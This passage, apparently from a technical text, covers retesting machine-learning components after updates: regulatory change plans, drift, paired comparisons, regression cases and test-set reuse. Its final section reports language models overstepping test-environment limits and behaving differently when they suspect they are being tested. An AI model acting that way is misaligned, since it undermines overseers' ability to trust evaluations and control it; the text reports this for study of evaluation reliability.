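A stricter target is the simplest case because the component has not changed, so earlier test results still count. Suppose the limit falls from 2 missed signs in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. An earlier test of 15,000 approaches without a miss is now too short, but another 15,000 without a miss would complete the longer test.

The old results also remain valid when the operating domain widens. If the pedestrian detector, with an average miss rate of 3.1%, is to work in snow, the testers need new encounters only in snow. Suppose it misses 15% of pedestrians in snow, and 4% of encounters occur in snow. The new average miss rate is 0.96 × 3.1% + 0.04 × 15%, or 3.6%.

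When the cut-off changes, the testers only need to recount from the stored scores, unless the developers chose the new cut-off by looking at the same images.

A small hardware change can greatly increase how often a component fails. Suppose a new processor is slightly slower, so the network handles ten images of each sign before the alert is due instead of twelve. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the component still needs six detections, so it now takes only five missed images to miss a sign, instead of seven. If errors are independent, the component's miss rate rises from 0.5 to 16 signs in 10,000, eight times its limit. A team that repeated only the per-image test would not detect this increase.

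### Tracing a change through the safety argument

Engineers usually write a safety argument as a tree, with the claim that the component is safe at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence and assumptions at the bottom. A large argument has too many pieces of evidence and assumptions for anyone to reread after every change. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes storing the tree in a database. Engineers give each piece of evidence tags, such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and write it as a metric or a logical formula wherever they can. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags and check whether each item they find is still true.

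The example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety argument treats false alarms as a nuisance and not a danger, on the assumption that whatever follows the vehicle keeps its distance. In simplified form, the formula is:

(gap behind ≥ braking distance of the follower) and (false detection) → (gap behind stays above 0 until the vehicle has stopped)

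Cheng and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Vehicles travel at 1.5 metres per second, 1.5 metres apart, and brake at 1 metre per second squared. Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 1.1 metres, which is less than the gap, so the assumption holds. The company then moves the vehicles to a factory where the followers carry heavier loads and brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared. A follower needs 2.8 metres to stop. If the vehicle in front brakes for a phantom obstacle, it stops after 1.1 metres. The follower has only 2.6 metres in which to stop, so they collide.

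A search for "braking distance" would find this formula. The network and its false alarm rate are unchanged, but false alarms are now dangerous. The engineers have to either set a limit for false alarms and test against it, or increase the gap between vehicles.

A computer treats an "if–then" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so it would report that the formula still holds in the new factory. The database therefore has to list the required gap as a separate assumption with its own check.

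If the search finds that all the evidence is still valid, the engineers update the stored values and close the task. If some of it has become invalid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. Sometimes the argument itself no longer fits and they have to rework it, for example after replacing a network that draws boxes with one that labels every pixel, because the two make different kinds of errors.

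Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how many affected items such searches miss. Because an argument can have gaps, they suggest repeating some tests even when all the evidence appears valid. Their other example has such a gap. They reason that a higher frame rate cannot reduce safety, because the vehicle travels less far between images. The distance does shrink, but if the airport system took twenty images a second and kept its rule of six detections in twelve, the twelve images would span 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2. They would resemble each other more, and the network would be more likely to miss a sign in all of them. A search for "distance" would not find that problem unless someone had tagged the confirmation rule.

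### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer can also agree with the regulator beforehand on what it will change and how it will test the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and issued the current version (2025) in August 2025. The plan is optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Without one, a manufacturer applies for a new authorisation for each significant change.

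A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms. The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and includes the acceptance criteria. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

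The protocol should include a comparison of each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small losses add up over several updates. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the developers, especially if it intends to reuse the same data.

If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The guidance allows a second test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This exception must be applied strictly, because a second attempt nearly doubles the chance that a version exactly at the limit will pass.

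A manufacturer that still wants to release the failed change will probably need a new authorisation, according to the FDA's 2024 text, though the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says it will definitely need one. Selling a device that deviates from its plan would generally break the law.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity falls by no more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, and the manufacturer releases it without a new authorisation. In another, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. That is an improvement, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply for a new authorisation.

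A second example concerns software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs equally well on them. It may not switch to thermal cameras, which the plan does not mention.

### One authorised plan and its results

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA's clearance letter (2025) for the software's change plan permits three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the scan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, who include the manufacturer's chief executive, report the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung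 capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The plan required sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and a drop of no more than 10 percentage points in either. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
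| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. The gain is small, at three more patients found and three fewer false alarms, and both intervals include zero.

The criteria are also lenient. A version with a true sensitivity of 32% would meet them, although it would detect over a fifth fewer patients with the disease than version 1. Comparing a new version with the old one can also preserve the old one's weaknesses. Both versions detected only 11.8% of the patients who had the disease but whose lung capacity was still close to normal.

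Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. Reusing these cases makes the comparison more precise and avoids the cost of a new study. But the cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the result provides little evidence about today's scanners and patients. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance how they will supplement or replace older data.

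Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of the device's original authorisation, but in its letter of 7 November 2025, the FDA treats it as an addition to a device that had been authorised without one.

### Rules in Europe, for vehicles and for aircraft

The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance definition must be. The term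 "substantial modification" also does not correspond directly to any term in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws. For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates since January 2021. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must assess before each update whether it affects a function covered by the vehicle's approval. If the approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval. The regulation does not set error rates or sample sizes, so how much a team retests after retraining a pedestrian detector depends on the manufacturer's analysis and the rules for that function.

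Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States classify design changes as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or any other characteristic that matters for airworthiness. Retraining a sign detector could hardly count as minor without test results, because its effect on reliability is still unknown. For conventional software, engineers analyse which parts of the program a change can affect and verify those parts again. This works poorly for a neural network, because retraining can alter every weight. ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, is still a draft.

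### Measuring drift with few labels

These rules help only if someone knows that something has changed. A component's operating environment can change while it is in service, as when airports repaint signs, hospitals buy new scanners, or people start riding electric scooters. Engineers call this drift. It can raise the component's error rate even if the component stays the same, and the increase is hard to detect because there are usually no correct answers in service to compare the outputs with.

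In medicine, the correct answer often arrives late. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a hospital that waited for final diagnoses would notice a problem about seven months after it began.

A team can also pay people to label a sample of images from service. Reviewers can find false alarms by checking only what the component reported, but misses are harder to find. If the airport network processes 10,000 images in service with the same scores as in the earlier test, then at a cut-off of 0.5 it misses 80 signs, somewhere among the 8,900 images in which it reported nothing. Reviewers can save work by checking more of the images that scored close to the cut-off and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

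| Score | Images | Share reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 330 | All | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,040 | 1 in 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 7,530 | 1 in 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 8,900 | 1,343 images | 38 | 80 |

They review 1,343 images instead of 8,900. The estimate is weakest in the last row, where one more or one fewer miss changes it by 10. The signs missed in that row are also the ones the network was most certain were not there.

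A second source of information can replace human labels. The locations of airport signs are known, so the operator can compare the aircraft's position with a map and record every sign the component failed to confirm. A car can check its camera against a laser scanner, but if both sensors miss the same objects, the check makes the camera seem more accurate than it is, as missing labels do.

Some warning signals can be monitored without knowing the correct answers, such as a change in the brightness of the images or, as in the London screening study, in how often the component reports something. However, these signals do not measure errors. Images can become darker without harming the detector, and the detector can fail to recognise a redesigned sign while average brightness stays the same.

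Shadow running, in which a component processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs, is a good way to try out a new version or a new camera. The team runs the new setup alongside the old one and labels the cases where their outputs differ. This misses errors that both setups make, and it can't show how drivers or doctors would respond to the new outputs.

### Safety performance indicators and alarm limits

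UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects field data to the safety argument through *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in that argument. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. As Herd and Heinemann explain, lagging indicators count outcomes, such as accidents or driver interventions. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

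Someone has to choose the thresholds. Suppose a fleet of aircraft passes 30,000 No Entry signs a month. At the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, the operator should expect an average of 6 misses a month, with more in some months by chance. The table assumes that misses are independent.

| Alarm at this many misses a month | False alarms if the rate is at the limit | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate doubles | Chance if it quadruples |
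|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | About 2 a year | 85% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 1 in 4 years | 54% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 1 in 60 years | 23% | 98% |

An alarm at 12 misses is a reasonable compromise if an investigation takes a lot of work. If it takes only an afternoon of looking at images, 9 is better. An operator whose component did much better than the limit in testing should base the alarm on the tested rate instead, because a rise from a tenth of the limit to half of it is a clear sign that something has changed.

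A small fleet cannot use this method. At 300 signs a month, a fleet with a miss rate at the limit would miss, on average, one sign in about a year and a half, so the operator needs indicators that respond sooner, such as the number of signs confirmed with exactly six detections.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann's subjective-logic method uses such an indicator to keep a running estimate of confidence in a claim. In their simulated car, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the traffic cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor converts the numbers of good frames and violations into belief, disbelief and uncertainty with the same formulas as CUBICS. It adds this new evidence to the old, then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames.

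The second step has a much larger effect than the first. The detector's test results give a belief of 0.956. Suppose two of the next ten frames are violations, which gives a disbelief of 2/12, or 0.17, for those ten frames. The first step, adding this evidence, lowers the belief only to 0.955. If the second step then moves 17% of that belief, it drops to 0.80. Returning to 0.95 would take about 7,500 frames without a violation, or more than twelve minutes at ten frames a second. Herd and Heinemann start with more uncertainty than the test counts alone imply, to allow for doubts about the test data, and this speeds up the recovery.

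The demonstration's settings would be too lax for a real car. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, although its miss rate would be nine times the rate in testing. A frame without cones counts as a good frame, so an hour on an empty road would increase confidence in a cone detector. An engineer who adopts the method should leave out empty frames and set the threshold much closer to the tested miss rate. The first step also adds the number of frames to the number of cones, as if they were the same kind of evidence.

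At ten frames a second, successive groups of ten frames are not independent, although the method assumes they are. Herd and Heinemann intend to address this in later work. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that a vehicle does not switch back and forth between normal and restricted operation. For indicators that rarely get new data, they propose increasing the uncertainty over time. A claim supported by a three-year-old test would then gradually weaken until someone repeated the test. This seems a sensible default for any learned component.

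### Full or partial remeasurement

Choosing between full and partial remeasurement is easier if the team considers the work of running tests separately from the work of collecting data. After a change to the software alone, the recordings and labels are still valid, and replaying all of them through the new version takes little besides computer time, so there is no good reason to replay only some. The team also has to add some recordings that the developers have never seen, because each reuse makes the old ones less independent.

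A new camera requires new recordings, because the old ones don't show what it would have captured. The team can mount the old and new cameras on the same aircraft, record a few hundred approaches in each kind of weather, and collect a full new set only where the results differ. This partial test can save months and is defensible if the cameras are similar in design, but it is risky for rare failures, because a few hundred approaches cannot show that a miss rate is still below 2 in 10,000.

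The main danger of partial tests is that they can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose a supplier introduces stronger image compression, which raises the airport network's miss rate per image from 0.08 to 0.105, and a new lens cover separately has the same effect. Each team tests its own change against the original system, so neither test measures the two changes together.

| Version | Miss rate per image | Missed signs in 10,000 |
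|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Either change alone | 0.105 | 0.7 |
| Both changes | 0.13 | 2.7 |

Each change alone passes by a wide margin, but together they exceed the limit of 2. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the effects add and that errors are independent, but compression may do more harm to images that a lens cover has already blurred. The team therefore has to test the version it will release, with every change included, at the level of both single images and confirmed signs.

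Delaying a release to retest it can also reduce safety. Suppose the fleet with 30,000 sign encounters a month uses the network that misses 43 signs in 10,000, mostly in low sun, and the developers report that a new version misses only 2. If they are right, each month of retesting leads to about 120 more missed signs. That would be a strong reason to release the new version early, but the developers' own figures are weak evidence that it is better. In the meantime, the operator can stop relying on the alert in low sun, which removes most of the danger without depending on an untested network.

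A workable policy is to replay all recordings after every change. The team also collects new data for whatever the change could affect and for a small random sample of everything else. If the random sample shows an unpredicted difference, the impact analysis was wrong, and the team should run a full test. The team should also run full tests at fixed intervals, even if no single change has required one.

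## Comparing the new version with the old one

Replaying the recordings through a new version gives the team a result from each version for every case. Suppose each case contains a pedestrian, and the old version missed 500 of 10,000 while the new one misses 400. The miss rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the 400 include some pedestrians that the old version detected.

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
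|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detected | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version missed | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version repairs 250 old errors and makes 150 new ones. These 150 are the regression cases, which machine-learning researchers call negative flips.

### New errors behind a better average

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures regression by the negative flip rate, the share of all cases that are regression cases, which is 1.5% here. This rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, so it is always small for an accurate component. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by the new error rate. Here, that gives 150 regression cases out of 400 misses, or 37.5%, so more than a third of the new version's misses would not have happened without the update.

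Whether that matters depends on where the new misses are. In this invented breakdown, most of the fixed misses are in good conditions, and a third of the new misses are in fog.

| Condition | Cases | Old misses | Repairs | Regression cases | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 200 | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Clear night | 2,000 | 150 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Rain | 800 | 90 | 25 | 35 | 100 |
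| Fog | 200 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 110 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 250 | 150 | 400 |

The detector has improved on average, but its miss rate in fog has risen from 30% to 55%, so anyone who walks mainly in fog is much worse off.

Regression cases can also do more harm than old errors of the same kind, because people and other parts of the system have adapted to the old errors. If drivers know that the detector is unreliable in low sun, they watch the road more closely then. They have no reason to do so in conditions where a new version has started to fail.

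Some regressions do not show up in an ordinary replay. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes images that both versions classify correctly but that only the new version misclassifies when they are slightly disturbed. The team should therefore also replay disturbed copies of its recordings.

Some regression cases come from chance in training rather than from the intended change. Retraining a network on the same data with a different random start changes some of its answers. A team can retrain the old version a few times to see how many regression cases occur without the intended change.

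### The paired test

Is the new version really better on average, or was it lucky with these 10,000 cases? McNemar's test answers this using only the 400 cases on which the versions disagree. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (repairs − regressions) / √(repairs + regressions)

which is (250 − 150)/√400, or 5. A fair coin would give 250 or more heads in 400 tosses about once in three million attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The estimated improvement is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4.

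If the team had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 cases, the same miss rates would have given a z of only 3.4. One set may contain more hard cases than the other, which makes the version tested on it look worse. A paired test runs both versions on the same cases, so the 250 that both miss cancel out. Two separate tests would need about 21,500 cases each, or 43,000 in all, to match the precision of the paired test.

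In a smaller test, using the same cases for both versions can decide whether the result is convincing. With 2,000 shared cases, the team could expect about 50 repairs and 30 regressions. That gives a z of 2.2, which is normally considered convincing, whereas two separate tests of 2,000 cases each would give an unconvincing 1.5.

Pairing helps because the versions make similar errors. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about 20 misses instead of 250, and a paired test would be no more precise than two separate tests of the same size. Pairing also helps little when failures are very rare. If the old version confirmed all 15,000 signs in its test, every sign the new version misses is a regression case, and the comparison adds nothing to the ordinary bound for a single version.

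The cases must be independent here too, so twelve images of one sign count as a single case. McNemar's test compares only the total numbers of repairs and regressions. The same test on the fog cases alone, with 5 repairs and 55 regressions, shows just as clearly that the new version is worse in fog.

### Training with fewer regressions

Developers can try to prevent regression cases during training. A common method is distillation, in which the new network learns to reproduce the old network's outputs as well as the correct answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) covers the ordinary case in which a team adds new data to the old and retrains. This improves average performance but causes many regression cases, so the paper proposes blending the weights of the old and new networks.

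*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds that the risk of regressions is greatest when developers add classes, for example by teaching a sign detector a new kind of sign. These regressions sometimes include cases that the old version classified confidently, so rechecking only the cases with scores near the cut-off is not enough.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews methods that limit the negative flip rate to zero or a small constant during training. In practice, one of these methods replaces the strict limit with a distillation penalty, which does not guarantee that the limit is met. The paper's own method only lets the existing model abstain, so it can lose correct answers but cannot introduce new wrong ones. The researchers set the cut-off for abstaining by counting the correct answers lost on separate groups of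 images.

A network trained to imitate its predecessor may also copy its mistakes. Another option is to keep the old version running next to the new one and report a pedestrian if either detects one. In the example, this leaves only the 250 misses that both versions share and no regression cases, but it takes more computing power and produces the false alarms of both versions.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

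A smaller, faster network may be worth installing if it detects signs about as well as the old one. The team then needs to show non-inferiority, meaning that any loss in detection performance is smaller than the margin, as in the FDA's intensive-care example.

The margin should come from the safety target. For the airport network, Pai's ceiling on the true miss rate is 0.124 per image. The old version missed 80 of 1,000 images, with an upper bound of 0.096, which leaves room for an increase of 2.8 percentage points. A team that expects further updates might allow half of that, 1.4 points, for this update.

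Suppose the new version misses 85 of the same 1,000 images, with 25 repairs and 30 regressions. The measured increase is 0.5 points, and its upper 95% bound is

0.5 + 1.645 × √55/1,000 × 100 = 1.7 points

This bound exceeds the margin, so the team has not shown non-inferiority. With 2,000 images and the same proportions, the bound would be just under 1.4 points and the new version would pass.

Finding no significant difference between 25 and 30 with McNemar's test does not show that the new version is no worse, although people often conclude that it does. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) rejects this inference. Accepting it would also reward poor testing, because a test on 50 images would hardly ever find a significant difference.

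The same paper uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy because a test of 2,000 items measures an accuracy of 0.95 to within about 1 point either way. It acknowledges that this margin does not reflect the consequences of errors and recommends a smaller one where they are serious. For a detector that is wrong 5% of the time, a 2-point margin would allow 40% more errors. This reasoning also underestimates the precision of paired tests. If two equally good versions disagree on 4% of cases, as in the pedestrian example, 2,000 items give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of only 1.1 points.

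### Testing every critical situation

A margin set only for average performance would hide the pedestrian detector's failure in fog. Each critical situation therefore needs its own margin, based on how far the old version is below the ceiling for that situation. If the old version is already at the ceiling in fog, there is no room for a margin, and the new version has to perform better there.

Many comparisons are likely to produce some false results by chance, but the team doesn't need to correct for this if a new version must pass in every situation. A version that is too dangerous in fog can be accepted only if it passes the fog test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, uses this argument for treatments that must show a benefit under every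 way of ranking the outcomes that the researchers planned. The analyst calculates the usual bound for each ranking and reports the worst.

As with separate ceilings, each extra test gives a good version another chance to fail. Giving it an 80% chance of passing in all four situations takes about 70% more cases per situation than giving it an 80% chance of passing in one.

A correction for multiple tests makes sense when the team searches for problems. Testing 108 situations for regressions at the 5% level gives about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 108, which removes nearly all the false alarms but also hides moderate regressions. For safety, leaving the level at 5% and retesting the suspicious situations on new recordings is better. Rain is one such situation in the pedestrian example, with 25 repairs and 35 regressions. Chance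 alone would produce a result at least this bad about one time in eight.

### Small losses over many updates

If the margin is measured from the previous version, it resets with every update. If the airport network's true miss rate is 8% and each update raises it by the full 1.4 points allowed, the rate reaches 12.2% after three updates and 13.6% after the fourth. Every version has passed its comparison, but the last one is above the ceiling of 12.4%.

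To stop this, the team has to test every version against the original acceptance threshold as well as against the previous version. A network with a true miss rate of 12.2% would very probably fail Pai's test, which allows a measured rate of at most 10%. The comparison with the previous version is still useful, because without it a single update could raise the miss rate all the way to the threshold and still pass.

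As in the FDA's change plans, the team should also compare each version directly with the first one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, compares two ways of tracking the total change. One adds up the confidence bounds from every accepted step, and the other compares the current version directly with the starting one. Suppose nine updates each show no measured change, with an upper bound of 0.8 points on the loss. Adding these bounds allows for a total loss of 7.2 points. A direct comparison has only one margin of error, perhaps 1.5 points, which is wider than the margin for a single update because versions that are further apart disagree on more cases.

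### Twenty candidates and one test set

Developers usually produce more than one new version. Suppose they train twenty candidates, all with a true miss rate of 0.11, which is above the limit of 0.10, and test each on the same 1,000 cases. By chance, each measured rate typically differs from 0.11 by about 0.01. If the candidates' errors are independent, the lowest of the twenty measured rates is about 0.092 on average, and the chance that at least one is 0.10 or lower is more than 97%. A team that chose the candidate with the lowest measured rate would install a component that is no better than the others and fails its requirement.

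Using a confidence bound helps but doesn't solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, a candidate must have no more than 84 misses. A candidate with a true miss rate of 0.11 passes about once in 250 tests, but if twenty such candidates are tested, at least one passes about 7% of the time. If all twenty are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, compared with 5% for a single candidate. In that case, it is essential to correct for the number of candidates, which lowers the number of misses allowed from 84 to about 73.

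Real candidates are usually derived from the same network and make many of the same errors, which weakens the effect. If their errors overlap as much as those of the two pedestrian detectors, the best score averages about 0.097, which still looks acceptable.

Selection can also happen gradually. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which a model that fails its test returns to an earlier stage. This is sensible, but developers learn a little more about the test set from each failure, and after ten rounds the test set is no longer independent of the component.

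### Sealed sets, reusable holdouts and test budgets

The simplest remedy is a sealed test set, which a separate team keeps and uses only for the final pass-or-fail decision. The developers choose among the twenty candidates on their own data and submit the winner. On the sealed set, the winner will again miss about 110 of 1,000 cases and almost certainly fail. The testers should then replace at least part of the set, and can give the old cases to the developers for training. This works well as long as new labelled data are affordable, which they may not be for 15,000 approaches to airport signs.

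*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to use the same test set many times. Developers never see the test set and get scores only through a program, which compares the score on the training data with the score on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ, it returns the test score with a little random noise and counts the query against a fixed limit. In an experiment on data with no pattern to learn, ordinary reuse made a classifier look more than 60% accurate, while the reusable holdout correctly showed that it was no better than chance.

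The method works less well for safety tests. Large networks often score almost perfectly on their training data, so the two scores nearly always differ and the budget runs out quickly. Developers can avoid this by using a separate development set for the comparison. The noise is a greater problem. It must be small compared with the limit, so a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 requires an enormous test set.

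Renggli and colleagues (2019) designed a way to size test sets for continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change to a program before adopting it. A development team specifies the condition for acceptance and the number of versions it wants to judge, and the software calculates how many test cases this requires. Pai's calculation with Hoeffding's inequality gave 26,393 images for one version. The same formula can be used to calculate how many images are needed to judge twenty versions.

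| How the team judges twenty versions | Images needed |
|---|---|
| A new test set for each version | 528,000 |
| One set, with all twenty versions fixed beforehand | 36,800 |
| One set, with developers told "pass" or "fail" after each version | 74,500 |

The last figure is higher because developers can react to each verdict. Twenty verdicts of "pass" or "fail" can form about a million different sequences, each leading to different versions, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. This still takes far less data than using new test sets. The calculation holds only if the developers learn nothing except the verdicts, so it no longer holds if they look even once at the images the network missed.

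Renggli and colleagues also reduce the number of labels needed. To measure the difference between the two pedestrian detectors, testers only have to label the 400 cases on which they disagree. This shows which version is better, but not whether either meets its limit.

### Why rankings survive reuse better than scores

Researchers have reused some public test sets thousands of times, so any damage from reuse should be visible in them. Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attribute the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images, not to years of reuse.

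This is good evidence that reuse does less harm than the theory allows for, probably in part because most models make similar errors. It supports using an old test set to choose between candidates, but not to reach a safety verdict, which depends on the score itself. A component that needs 95% accuracy and loses 11 points on new images has failed, even if it is still the best available. This is true whether the drop comes from reuse or from harder images.

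### Carrying old evidence over to a new version

The new version can process the old recordings, so much of the old evidence does not have to be carried over. Evidence from experience that nobody can replay, such as years of service in which the component influenced what happened, would have to be. IEC 61508 accepts such experience only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, call this too strict, because a small change makes the evidence less relevant but not worthless. It is difficult to work out how much relevance the evidence loses.

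Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 for a single system. To extend it to a new version, the assessor also states a confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with the simplest case, in which the old failure probability p is known exactly. Without any tests of the new version, its expected failure probability is at most

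1 − (1 − p) · c

If the old version misses 1 sign in 10,000 and there is 99% confidence that the new one is no worse, this gives an upper bound of 101 misses in 10,000 for the new version. The bound is so high because the remaining 1% allows for the new version missing every sign. A short test rules that out. The other values below follow from the method's formula for a test without failures.

| Signs the new version has confirmed without a miss | Worst-case expected misses in 10,000, if c is 99% | If c is 90% |
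|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.4 |

Both values are below the limit of 2 after 1,000 signs, whereas the classical test needs 15,000. This reduction depends almost entirely on c and on an old miss rate that would take a very long record to establish. The expected rate never falls below 1 in 10,000, so even an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can only claim that it is as good as the old one.

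Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version fails either once in 10 runs or once in 1,000, and both rates are equally likely. After 50 runs without a failure, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000. But the developers may have improved only the higher rate, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50. A version with the higher rate is then more likely to complete 50 runs without a failure, and the expected rate after the same test is 6.3 in 1,000.

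In examples from Salako and colleagues with a target of one failure in 100 million runs, a short record for the old version means the method requires more runs of the new version than if the assessor had ignored the old one. A longer record reduces that number, but beyond roughly 500 million failure-free runs, more good experience with the old version starts to weaken the claim for the new one. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a new version that is unreliable precisely when the old one is excellent, and the method uses that worst case. The result shows that the assessor needs to state more about how the two versions are related, not that a good record is bad evidence.

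*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper sets 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work. After such a change, the same amount of old evidence may well replace even fewer new scenarios, because retraining can alter the failure rate within every situation.

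So where could the value of c come from? Salako and colleagues recommend the record of similar changes, meaning how often supposed improvements have made things worse. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the share of accepted updates that do not improve the chosen metric on a locked reference set. If 3 of a team's last 20 updates brought no improvement, a c of 99% is hard to defend. (The count is a little harsh, since it includes ties, and BRIDGE's own experiments used tables of data instead of images.)

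The strongest argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one comes from the design. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so that the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too. Similarly, running the old detector next to the new one and reporting whatever either detects means that the combined system can miss only what the old detector would have missed. A retrained network used alone can also miss what the old one detected, as the 150 regression cases show.

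### Language models that recognise tests

A pedestrian detector processes a test image the same way it would process that image on the road. Developers of large language models cannot assume that their models behave the same in tests as in use, because a model may detect from the details of a scenario that it is a test and respond differently.

For example, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 unsafely overstepped the limits of its test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

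Some awareness of tests never appears in a model's text, so Anthropic also looks for it in the model's internal activity. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that such awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema mainly criticises the card for saying little or nothing about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

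A simple equation shows how this affects the comparison:

measured rate = a · r_test + (1 − a) · r_real

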